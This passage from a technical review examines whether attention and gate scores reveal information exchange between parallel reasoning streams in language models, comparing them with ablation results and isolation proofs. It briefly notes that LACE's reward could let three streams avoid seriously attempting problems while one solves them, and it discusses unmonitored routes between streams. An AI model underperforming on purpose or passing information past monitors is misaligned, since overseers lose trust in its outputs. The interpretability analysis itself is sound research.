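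A separate analysis of attention in four router models fits this account. In the eight-stream models, a few heads in layer 9 put 85% to 94% of their cross-stream attention on the same position in another stream. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also traced where the information might have started by combining attention within a stream before and after one crossing between streams. Between 37% and 42% of this traced attention came from within four tokens of the reading position, whereas an even spread would give about 3.5%.

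Much less of it came from visible copies of the missing word. In the eight-stream model with 30% masking, 0.1% came from the same position in peers where the word was visible, and 7.2% from the same position in peers where it was also masked. If the model looked up positions regardless of masking, visible words should have received more than twice as much as masked ones, since 70% of tokens are visible.

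Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the positional shortcut that aligned copies make possible. They acknowledge that their evidence is attention weights, averaged over heads and limited to the largest sources. Still, the shortcut would be useless for real reasoning streams, where a peer's lemma could appear anywhere.

One of their text samples shows how unreliable the recovery is. All four streams contain a masked copy of the same story about a rhinoceros called Roxy. One copy shows only the start of her name, and when the model continues that copy, it calls her Remy, even though her full name is visible in other streams.

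### Moving a specific fact

Fact retrieval is a harder test than recovering masked words because the answer appears in only one stream. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained small four-layer models specifically to find a fact in another stream, and the larger ones often succeeded, so the link can support retrieval in principle. This result leaves open whether ordinary language training also teaches models to do this.

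The first test of the TinyStories models uses a short record, such as an exchange in which two children give their names. A different stream must complete a sentence with the right names, chosen from five candidates. The test has only eight examples, and the best model got five right, a score of 0.625 compared with a chance rate of 0.2. A model that guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least five right, and at least one of eight independent guessing models would do so about 8% of the time.

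The best score also came from a model with fixed communication positions, the kind that got almost no benefit from the link on masked words. All four fixed-position models answered every question correctly when the record and the question were in one sequence, so they could do the task but mostly failed across streams. The router models scored between 0.125 and 0.375 even in one sequence, so their failure is weak evidence about the link. This test doesn't include a condition with the link disabled.

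In a second set of tests, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues added BatchParScale to the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B and trained three versions on web text with 0%, 30% and 50% of the tokens masked. The two versions trained with masking predicted masked tokens better with the link than without it, by about 14 and 10 percentage points, but the results for facts were different.

| Test | Link on (0%, 30%, 50% masked) | Link off (0%, 30%, 50% masked) | Chance |
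|---|---|---|---|
| Access code hidden in a peer | 9.4%, 11.2%, 10.2% | 10.7%, 11.7%, 13.3% | 10% |
| Two facts in two peers | 26%, 22%, 30% | 35%, 34%, 29% | 25% |
| WikiHop | 23%, 27%, 21% | 6%, 13%, 11% | about 5% |

In the access-code test, the streams without the code did no better than chance, while the stream with it almost always answered correctly. The second test requires combining two facts. One peer contains the fact that Aria gave a project a reference code, another contains the fact that Nora should use Aria's reference, and the reader has to find Nora's code. Ordinary Qwen3-0.6B solves both tests perfectly when all the text is in one sequence.

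Disabling the link seemed to improve the two-fact results for two of the three models. The largest difference was 12 points, which is just under two standard errors with 100 questions, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues accept that it may be noise.

The exception is WikiHop, a benchmark of questions about several documents, where cutting the link lowered accuracy by 10 to 17 points. This is weak evidence that the model reads documents in other streams, because the same models scored only 20% or 21% with everything in one sequence, so they weren't making much use of the documents there either.

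A control further weakens the WikiHop result. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned one model on WikiHop questions with the link and another without it. The model without the link had no access to the documents, yet it scored 23%, about the same as the web-trained models with their link enabled. The fine-tuned model with the link scored 30%, and with 100 questions that 7-point gain could easily be chance. A model can evidently score above 20% using only the question, the candidate answers and its existing knowledge. The web-trained models' scores of 6% to 13% with the link disabled may therefore partly reflect damage from disabling a link they had always had.

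Other fine-tuning tests confirm how much the baseline matters. On QASC, a science quiz, the best linked model scored 47.2%, far above the isolated model's 18.5% but only slightly above the 45.4% scored by a base model given just the question and answer options. On a synthetic quiz designed to prevent models from answering from the question and options alone, the best linked model scored 16.4%, compared with 11.7% for the isolated one and 98.4% for a model with all the evidence in one sequence.

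Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also tested BatchParScale as a controller for teams of agents, with one stream per agent. In two simple coordination games, it scored marginally better than a transformer that kept each agent's history separate (−18.9 against −19.2 and −19.6 against −19.7, where higher is better). It found more targets in a search-and-rescue task (19.4 against 18.4 out of 20) but did worse at controlling a simulated running robot (85 against 95). The link therefore had no consistent benefit in these tests. Because the models with and without it were trained separately, the comparison doesn't show whether the trained agents relied on it.

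### Bridge with and without peers

The evidence for Bridge comes from real mathematical reasoning. Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with four linked streams, then ran the same weights with different numbers of streams. They averaged accuracy over six competition benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem. The last column gives the share of attention that would go to peers if each stream spread its Bridge attention evenly, not a measured share.

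| Number of streams | Average accuracy | Even share on peers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 31.0% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 31.3% | 0.88 |
| 16 | 30.9% | 0.94 |

Going from one stream to eight raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by between 0.6 and 4.1 points.

This comparison isolates the effect of having peers. The weights are the same in every row, so the extra parameters and the training can't explain the difference. Running a single stream is equivalent to masking every peer before the softmax and giving their share of the attention to the reader.

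Damage from isolation is less of a concern here than in BatchParScale. In ordinary use, one stream often keeps running after the others have finished, so the model has some experience of working without peers. Its accuracy with one stream was also almost identical to the 29.4% of a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no Bridge blocks. If isolation badly harmed the model, we would expect a lower score, unless training with Bridge had improved it by about the same amount.

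The size of Bridge's updates would have been a poor guide to this effect. They are small relative to the residual stream, and smaller than those of a comparison model with extra feed-forward blocks, which averaged only 28.3% on these benchmarks. Because the updates include what a stream contributes to itself, a better measure to compare with the 1.9 points would be the difference between a block's output with and without peers on the same text.

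The number of streams is not a good guide either. If attention were spread evenly across streams, the share going to peers would rise from 0.75 with four streams to 0.94 with sixteen, while accuracy stays between 30.9% and 31.3%. The attention weights are unpublished, so we don't know how closely they follow an even spread. If they do, a plot of cross-stream attention mass would suggest that exchange increases with more streams, even though accuracy shows no additional benefit.

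The test also doesn't show what the peers contribute. They may pass on useful intermediate results, or they may push each stream towards the answer that most streams were already likely to give, which would resemble a majority vote held during generation. When Dong and colleagues combined Bridge with ordinary majority voting, the results differed by model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.7% with Bridge and 36.4% without the extra blocks. An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama scored 30.4% with Bridge and 30.5% without, so voting alone recovered the whole benefit that Bridge had brought to the accuracy of single responses.

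Responses to the same problem were also slightly more alike with Bridge, averaging 90.4 out of 100 on a text similarity score, compared with 90.1 without the extra blocks. The increase could come from information exchanged between streams, or from Bridge producing more correct solutions, which may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do.

Dong and colleagues' results establish that the model performs better with peers present, which an attention plot could not show. Replacing the peers, as described in the previous section, would narrow down the possible explanations for this improvement.

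### What the LACE plots average over

Li and colleagues use gates and attention weights to explain how their four linked streams collaborate. Their first plot shows the final layer's gate values over about 2,000 generation steps, which lie roughly between 0.77 and 0.87 and tend to be highest in the middle. They take this to mean that the streams integrate each other's insights while reasoning, then become more independent as they write their answers.

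Their token-level plots lead them to a different conclusion about the end. In these plots, the gates are high when a stream begins to explore a problem and again when it assesses its own solution after giving the answer. The tokens with the highest average gate values, over all streams and problems from AIME 2025, are line breaks, parts of the word "exploration", and words such as "evaluate", "summary" and "best". If high gates mean collaboration, the streams consult each other closely at about the same stage as they are said to become more independent. These two interpretations conflict, but the measurements don't have to, because the plots may cover different layers and streams of different lengths reach their self-assessments at different steps.

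The differences between tokens are also small. The twenty highest averages lie between 0.604 and 0.647, and Li and colleagues don't report the average over all tokens. They also don't mention a minimum number of occurrences, and without one, rare tokens can easily make the list because their averages vary more. Many of the top tokens belong to the fixed format that every solution has to follow, so the gate may be responding to the format. None of these plots distinguishes peers' material from the stream's own, because the gate scales both.

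For the attention weights inside the side path, Li and colleagues calculate a ratio:

$$r_{\text{cross}}=\frac{\bar{A}_{\text{cross}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{self}}+\bar{A}_{\text{cross}}}$$

The numerator is the average weight on a single peer, and $\bar{A}_{\text{self}}$ is the average weight on the stream itself. An even spread therefore gives 0.5 for any number of streams. After supervised training on Li and colleagues' own data, the ratio was 0.353. If each stream's four weights add up to 1, it puts about 0.38 on itself and 0.62 on its three peers combined. Training on an existing dataset with less varied solutions gave 0.307, or about 0.57 on the peers combined. Li and colleagues take the higher ratio as a sign of stronger communication.

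They then multiply this ratio by the gate to get a "synchronization" score for each layer, calculated on recorded solutions. In the text, they describe layer 26 as consistently the strongest. The published values support this for the 4-billion-parameter model, where layer 26 scores 0.224, but in the smaller model after reinforcement learning, layer 18 scores highest, at 0.300, compared with 0.290 for layer 26. The score omits the size of the vectors that the side path adds, so even a clear peak would not show where the peers have most influence.

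The scores also don't follow accuracy closely. Reinforcement learning raised synchronization by an average of 0.047 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 3.3 points in the smaller model and 13.4 in the larger one during the same stage, while on AIME 2024 both gained about 13 points. This isn't strong evidence against the score, because reinforcement learning changes many other things about a model. But these results give no reason to treat synchronization as a measure of useful exchange.

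### Accuracy and self-selection in LACE

Each stream in LACE labels its own solution as the best, a success or a failure. Exactly one stream should label its solution the best, and that stream's answer counts as the model's answer. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model with separately trained alternatives.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, average | 13.3% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
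| Independent samples, majority vote | 13.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| Isolated streams with self-selection | 6.7% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| LACE | 16.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% |

LACE has the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The AIME differences are less certain than they look because each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Another table in the paper gives LACE's accuracy on AIME 2025 as 20.0%, which is one more correct answer.

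The isolated streams are the closest comparison because they used the same data format, supervised training and reinforcement learning. But LACE had an extra training stage to prepare its new layers. The difference between the two models combines the effects of that training, the added parameters and the link, so it doesn't show what would happen if the streams were disconnected in the finished LACE model.

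Li and colleagues regard the labels as evidence of communication, since a stream should need information about its peers to determine whether it is the best. After reinforcement learning, on every AIME problem, exactly one stream labeled itself the best. But this also happened on 86.7% of problems when the streams were isolated. If each stream had independently labeled itself the best a quarter of the time, exactly one would have done so on only 42% of problems.

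This may be because the prompt includes each stream's number. Streams can learn a convention, such as the first one always claiming to be the best, without exchanging information. On LiveBench, the linked model's advantage was larger (85.5% against 49.0%), so its streams may be doing more than following a convention there.

The chosen stream was also much more accurate than the others. On AIME 2024, LACE scored 20.0% with self-selection, while the average over four streams without the labels was 7.5%. If both figures come from the same solutions, the three streams that weren't chosen averaged about 3%, far below the 12.5% that independent samples scored. LACE may be good at recognising the correct stream, but it may also have trained one stream to solve the problem and the other three to do little.

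The reward for reinforcement learning permits that division of labour because it depends only on the answers that streams label as the best or as a success. A stream that labels itself a failure isn't penalised, even if it never seriously attempts the problem. Distinguishing recognition from a fixed division would require knowing how often each numbered stream is chosen, which Li and colleagues don't report. The isolated streams had the same reward and did much worse, so the link may well help, but successful self-selection alone doesn't establish that.

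Preliminary results for an 8-billion-parameter version show a different pattern. On AIME 2024, the answers it chose were right 16.7% of the time, while its streams averaged 27.5%. A problem counts as wrong if the streams don't choose exactly one winner, which could explain the gap. The streams' average is still well above the 10.8% scored by a comparable single-stream model, so any benefit from LACE at this size doesn't come from self-selection.

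Li and colleagues illustrate the collaboration with a problem that asks for the sum of all bases $b>9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The valid bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. The first stream finds both bases, and its text describes it as the best. The second also reaches 70, and its text describes its solution as resembling "the reference". Li and colleagues see this as an early stop, in which a stream recognises a peer's better solution and doesn't finish its own. But the second stream's printed solution contains a complete derivation.

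The fourth stream finds only base 21 and gives 21 as the sum. It then describes its solution as correct and labels it a success, although two of the other streams have the right answer. The colours in the plot correspond to gate values between 0.55 and 0.69, so the path is open in all four streams, but the fourth still doesn't correct its answer.

### The missing test in LACE

None of the LACE experiments disables the path between streams in a trained model. The closest one changes how streams are identified. In a text-based cooking game, removing the stream number from the rotary encoding lowered the best score from 67.6 to 66.7, and removing it from the prompt lowered the score to 64.5. Information could still pass between the streams in both conditions.

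Li and colleagues also increased the number of streams in the same game from 4 to 8 and 16 without retraining. The best score rose from 67.6 to 83.1, but more attempts raise the best score even when they are independent. The average score, which avoids this problem, rose only from 38.1 to 40.6 and then stayed there. A single-stream model trained separately averaged 39.2. They don't report a score for the LACE model itself with a single stream, which would have allowed the same kind of comparison as in Bridge.

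An appendix gives a mathematical argument that linked streams fail together less often than independent ones. The conclusion follows from the assumption that each stream avoids the mistakes its peers have already made. An experiment would be needed to test whether the trained streams do this.

The plots therefore don't prove that the streams depend on their peers, that the timing of the gates matters, or that the layers with the highest synchronization have the greatest effect. Masking only the peers inside the side path would test whether the streams depend on them, without removing each stream's own material. Shuffling the gate values between tokens would test whether timing matters, and masking peers one layer at a time would begin to test the claim about layers.

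### Applying the test to shared caches

Bridge's comparison of one stream with several would also suit LaneRoPE, because only the presence of peers would differ between the conditions. Cesa and colleagues point out that their encoding reduces to ordinary rotary encoding with only one stream. The bias towards a stream's own text also has no effect in that case, because it raises every score equally and the softmax cancels it.

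In *Hogwild! Inference*, the model was trained on single streams, so a drop in accuracy without peers would be hard to attribute to unfamiliar input. Multi-Stream LLMs need a more selective test, because Su and colleagues treat the user's input as a stream, and cutting every link would leave the thinking stream without a question. The experimenter therefore has to block only the links between generated streams.

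### Scores and interventions compared

| Score | Intervention | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BatchParScale: the router selects mostly masked tokens in layers 1 and 2 | Disabling the link lowers accuracy on masked tokens by 12 to 16 points | Broad agreement, but damage may explain part of the drop |
| BatchParScale: a story gives other stories and random tokens equal attention (0.27) | Enabling the link lowers the reader's loss by 0.75 and 0.81 | Unclear, because the switch also affects the copy of the reader's story |
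| BatchParScale: random streams give stories 0.22 to 0.23 of their attention | Enabling the link raises the reader's loss by 0.16 to 0.18 | Poor: similar attention accompanies an opposite effect |
| Bridge: updates are small relative to the residual stream | Going from eight streams to one lowers accuracy by 1.9 points | Poor: the small updates matter |
| LACE: gate values, cross-stream ratio and synchronization | None in the trained model | Untested |

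## Can a model be built so that its scores show what it uses?

After finding a large score on a link, an experimenter still has to cut the link to learn whether the model needed it. But if a peer's position has a weight of exactly zero, its value vector adds nothing, whatever it contains. A designer can therefore guarantee that two streams exchange nothing by setting every weight between them to zero. An open link shows only that information could have passed, not that one stream used the other.

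### Where exact zeros come from

B must be masked before the softmax to keep both its value and its key from affecting A. In the three-token example, setting B's weight to zero after the softmax leaves weights of 0.67 on the prompt and 0.09 on A's own token. If B's key then changes so that its score rises from 1 to 3, those weights fall to 0.26 and 0.04, and the output shrinks from (0.85, 0.18) to (0.33, 0.07). This happens because B's key still affects the softmax denominator, even though its value never enters the sum.

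Masks, binary gates such as those in Cache-to-Cache, and positions that BatchParScale's router leaves out all produce exact zeros. A mask that the designer fixes in advance holds for every input. A closed gate covers only its own layer. The router's zeros hold only for the current text, because the router might have selected the position if B had written something else. The content of an unselected position can also still get through, because a selected token later in B may already have read that position.

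### An isolation theorem

In *Visual Para-Thinker*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the gradient scores) built a model that examines an image along four paths, for example one per quadrant, and then writes a summary. They call a path isolated if its hidden states and output tokens don't depend on what the other paths contain or whether those paths exist. Their theorem is that the model's attention rule isolates the paths. As in ParaThinker, a token in a path can attend only to the prompt and to earlier tokens of the same path. Xu and colleagues justify the theorem only by pointing to this rule, but it can be fully proved by a short induction over layers and tokens.

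1. Each token's embedding depends only on the token. Its position number depends only on the prompt and on how far along its own path it is, because all paths start from the same number.
2. Suppose that the vectors entering some layer at path 1's positions depend only on the prompt and path 1. Their queries, keys and values then do too. The prompt comes first, so its own vectors can't depend on any path. The mask removes the other paths before the softmax, and the feed-forward network treats each position separately, so the vectors entering the next layer also depend only on the prompt and path 1.
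3. The last layer's prediction therefore depends only on the prompt and path 1. The sampled token joins path 1, and the argument repeats for the next one.

If path 2's position numbers continued from path 1's, its distance from the prompt would depend on path 1's length, even with no attention between the paths. The proof also assumes that each path draws its own random numbers. If all paths shared one random sequence, an extra token in path 1 could change what path 2 samples.

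An attention plot can't show information flowing between streams that are isolated from each other. The maps for Visual Para-Thinker show path 1 concentrating on the top left of an image and path 4 on the bottom right. These paths can't read each other, and they divide the image this way because the training data gave each path its own region. If the streams were linked, the same pattern might be taken for coordination.

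The guarantee ends with the summary, which can attend to every path. The theorem doesn't show which path the answer relied on.

### Why a gate of 0.01 guarantees nothing

Suppose one entry of B's vector is +4 if its lemma gives the factor 5 and −4 if it gives 7. A gate of 0.01 shrinks these values to +0.04 and −0.04, but a later layer with a weight of 100 restores them, so A can still distinguish the two lemmas. Rounding might erase such a small difference when the model adds it to a large number, but a designer can't rely on this because it depends on the text.

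*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) derives a general result for a softmax that mixes the outputs of earlier layers. If a source with weight $\alpha$ changes by a vector $u$ that doesn't affect the weights, the mixture changes by $\alpha u$. As long as the scores are finite, the mixture responds to changes in at least $d-1$ of the source's $d$ independent directions. In ordinary attention, the value and output matrices can discard more directions, but a small weight alone doesn't block any.

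### Closing every other route

Even an exact zero on the direct link is not enough if a detour stays open. Suppose A may read C, C may read B, and A may not read B. With rows for the readers A, B and C, columns for the streams they read, and 1 for a permitted link, the permissions for one layer are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\0&1&0\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

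The entry for A reading B is 0 in $M$ but 1 in $M^2$, so B's content can reach A in two layers. This is attention rollout with permissions instead of weights. If the graph includes every route, a zero here does prove that nothing could pass.

Text is the route most likely to be missing from the cross-stream scores. Suppose stream B writes "$n^5-n$ is a multiple of 5" in a shared file, and the software pastes the file into A's prompt. A can then use the lemma even if every attention weight between the streams is zero, because A's heads attend to the sentence as part of A's own prompt. Closing this route requires controlling which text each stream receives. Monitoring it is easier, because a log of the pasted text shows exactly what A was given.

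### Forcing exchange through a few positions

A designer can limit the exchange between streams to a few positions, as BatchParScale does with its communication positions. Replacing the vectors at those positions in every layer then replaces everything a token can read directly from the other streams.

This narrows the search but doesn't show what the streams sent. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,257 needs about 16, so one vector could in principle encode a thousand tokens. A trained model is unlikely to pack information that densely, but one position could easily carry a whole lemma. Allowing only one of 16 symbols per message would limit each message to 4 bits, although somebody would still have to work out what the symbols mean.

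### Attention Residuals: weights over earlier layers

Some recent models expose a different kind of route, from earlier layers to later ones. An ordinary residual stream is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so no score shows which of them a layer draws on. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced this sum with a learned softmax:

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to l}=\frac{\exp\left(w_l^{\top}\,\text{norm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(w_l^{\top}\,\text{norm}(v_j)\right)}$$

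Here $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, with attention and feed-forward networks counted as separate layers. Each layer has one learned query $w_l$, which is the same for all tokens, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do. The normalisation stops vectors from getting more weight just because they are long, but the sum uses the unnormalised $v_i$. A weight here therefore doesn't measure contribution, and neither does an ordinary attention weight.

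To save memory, the block version adds up the outputs within each of about eight blocks. Each layer can then draw on the embedding, the finished blocks and the unfinished block it belongs to. Kimi K3, a large model that uses this version, has 93 layers, but Su notes that no layer has more than nine sources to draw on.

Anyone can read these weights off the forward pass. In the Kimi Team's heat maps, most layers give the largest weight to the layer just before them, the embedding keeps some weight throughout, and a few layers also give weight to much earlier layers. The team interprets these long-range connections as learned shortcuts, but did not remove them to see what changed.

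### Can such weights be read instead of tested?

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, cut them in two models with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, both from a public codebase and neither of them the Kimi Team's own. One learned its weights over depth as part of its training. The other, the baseline, is an ordinary transformer that the software runs as if it had Attention Residuals, with all queries set to zero and a fixed bias of 3 in favour of the current block. With $S$ sources, the current block then always gets

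$$\frac{e^{3}}{S-1+e^{3}}$$

which falls from 0.953 for two sources to 0.742 for eight and averages 0.840. The measured average was also 0.840. The baseline's weights would make a tidy heat map, but they contain nothing except this formula.

Each of 200 lookup prompts paired two to four names with words and asked which of four words belonged to one of the names. The trained model got 54% right and the baseline got 56%, while guessing would give 25%. Javadov then removed one group of sources at a time and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, which is equivalent to masking before the softmax. He measured the effect as the drop in the correct answer's log probability.

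In the baseline, removing the current block lowered the log probability by 8.24, and removing any other group changed it by 0.02 or less. The effects varied much more in the trained model, shown here separately for the inputs to attention and to feed-forward layers.

| Source | Weight, attention | Drop when removed | Weight, feed-forward | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
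| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Last finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In both kinds of layer, removing the source with the most weight does not do the most damage. In the feed-forward layers, the embedding has less than half the current block's weight, but removing it does five times the damage. The last finished block gets nearly a tenth of the weight, yet removing it has almost no effect. The effects also vary with depth. The embedding matters in the feed-forward layers of the first third of the network, the current block mainly in the first third, and the older blocks in the attention layers of the last third.

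Javadov concludes that exposing the routing is "necessary but not sufficient" for interpreting it. On this view, the weights have to be part of training, and even then they only suggest which routes to test. There is good evidence that exposing the routing is not sufficient, but the experiments don't test whether it is necessary. It may not be, since researchers have traced information through ordinary transformers by patching and knockout. The experiments also used only one model of each kind, so it is unclear whether the weights have to be trained from the start or could be added to a finished model later.

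Weights and ablation effects agree better in the baseline, where the four groups rank in the same order on both measures even though the weights were never learned. Agreement between scores and ablation effects therefore doesn't show that a model uses the scores to choose its sources.

The mismatch in the trained model may be smaller than it appears in the table. The weights are averages over all layers at the final token of correctly solved prompts, while the ablations cover all 200 prompts and aren't limited to that token. Early layers have few sources, so the embedding could have a much larger weight there than its average of 0.228. Some of the 6.38 may also be damage from the ablation itself. Where the embedding and the current block are the only sources, removing the embedding forces all the weight onto the current block, which the softmax never did in training. Occasionally removing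 random sources during training would make the model more used to ablations.

These objections don't explain why the last finished block had almost no effect at any depth. But Javadov points out that a route can carry information that other routes supply when that route is cut.

### From depth to streams

Weight and effect probably also differ in parallel streams, because the causes are the same: vectors of different lengths, overlapping sources, and content that has already travelled by another route. The baseline also applies, since Bridge's untrained blocks are a similar case.

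Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers when the sources were nearly identical running totals. It was about 0.6 when each source contained only what had changed. The lower figure comes from their own reimplementation, since the Kimi Team's formula already uses separate outputs instead of running totals. Streams that restate the same prompt overlap in much the same way. They give a softmax nearly identical choices, so similar weights need not mean that the model relies on the streams equally.

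A layer in Kimi K3 selects among at most nine sources at a single token, so an experimenter can remove each in turn. This is harder with parallel streams, because a stream may have thousands of peer tokens to read, and a peer's text can change in response to the stream's own.

Weights over depth also can't replace cross-stream scores. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that routing over depth is a separate axis from attention along the text. Suppose a layer in stream A puts 0.6 of its depth weight on an earlier attention layer, which gave stream B 0.3 of its attention. Multiplying the two gives 0.18, but this product is another rollout and has the same weaknesses as before.

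### What it costs

In Xu and colleagues' tests of Visual Para-Thinker, adding the mask that isolates the reasoning paths raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all eight benchmarks, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The V* visual search benchmark took 312 seconds, compared with 1,197 seconds for a majority vote over four separate answers. But the paths in the training data were written independently, so linking them would have offered little benefit. Isolation could do much more harm when each stream holds part of a proof.

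Reports disagree about how much Attention Residuals improve a model and how much they slow it down. The Kimi Team found that the block version matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computing power, while slowing training by less than 4% and generation by less than 2%. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, measured a similar advantage of 1.35 times. In Luo and colleagues' version with 7.6 billion parameters, however, perplexity rose from 17.43 to 18.58 and training processed 42% fewer tokens per second. Their use of running totals may explain the worse predictions, and the speed depends heavily on the software. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a naive version which attends to every layer separately triples the stored activations, and that recomputing some of them avoids this.

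The weights that are easiest to read don't perform best. In one of the Kimi Team's comparisons, an ordinary model had a loss of 1.766. Using the same fixed weights for every token reduced the loss to 1.749. Letting the weights vary with the earlier outputs reduced it to 1.737, and also computing the query from the current state reduced it to 1.731.

Qin and colleagues go further in the same direction with a model that applies four softmaxes over depth at each layer, then mixes the results with gates. Three of the softmaxes act on sources blended with up to 11 preceding tokens. The model's "streams" are four views of one text, not lines of reasoning. This design raised the advantage over an ordinary model from 1.35 to 1.58 times, but most of the weights no longer correspond to a layer's output at a single token.
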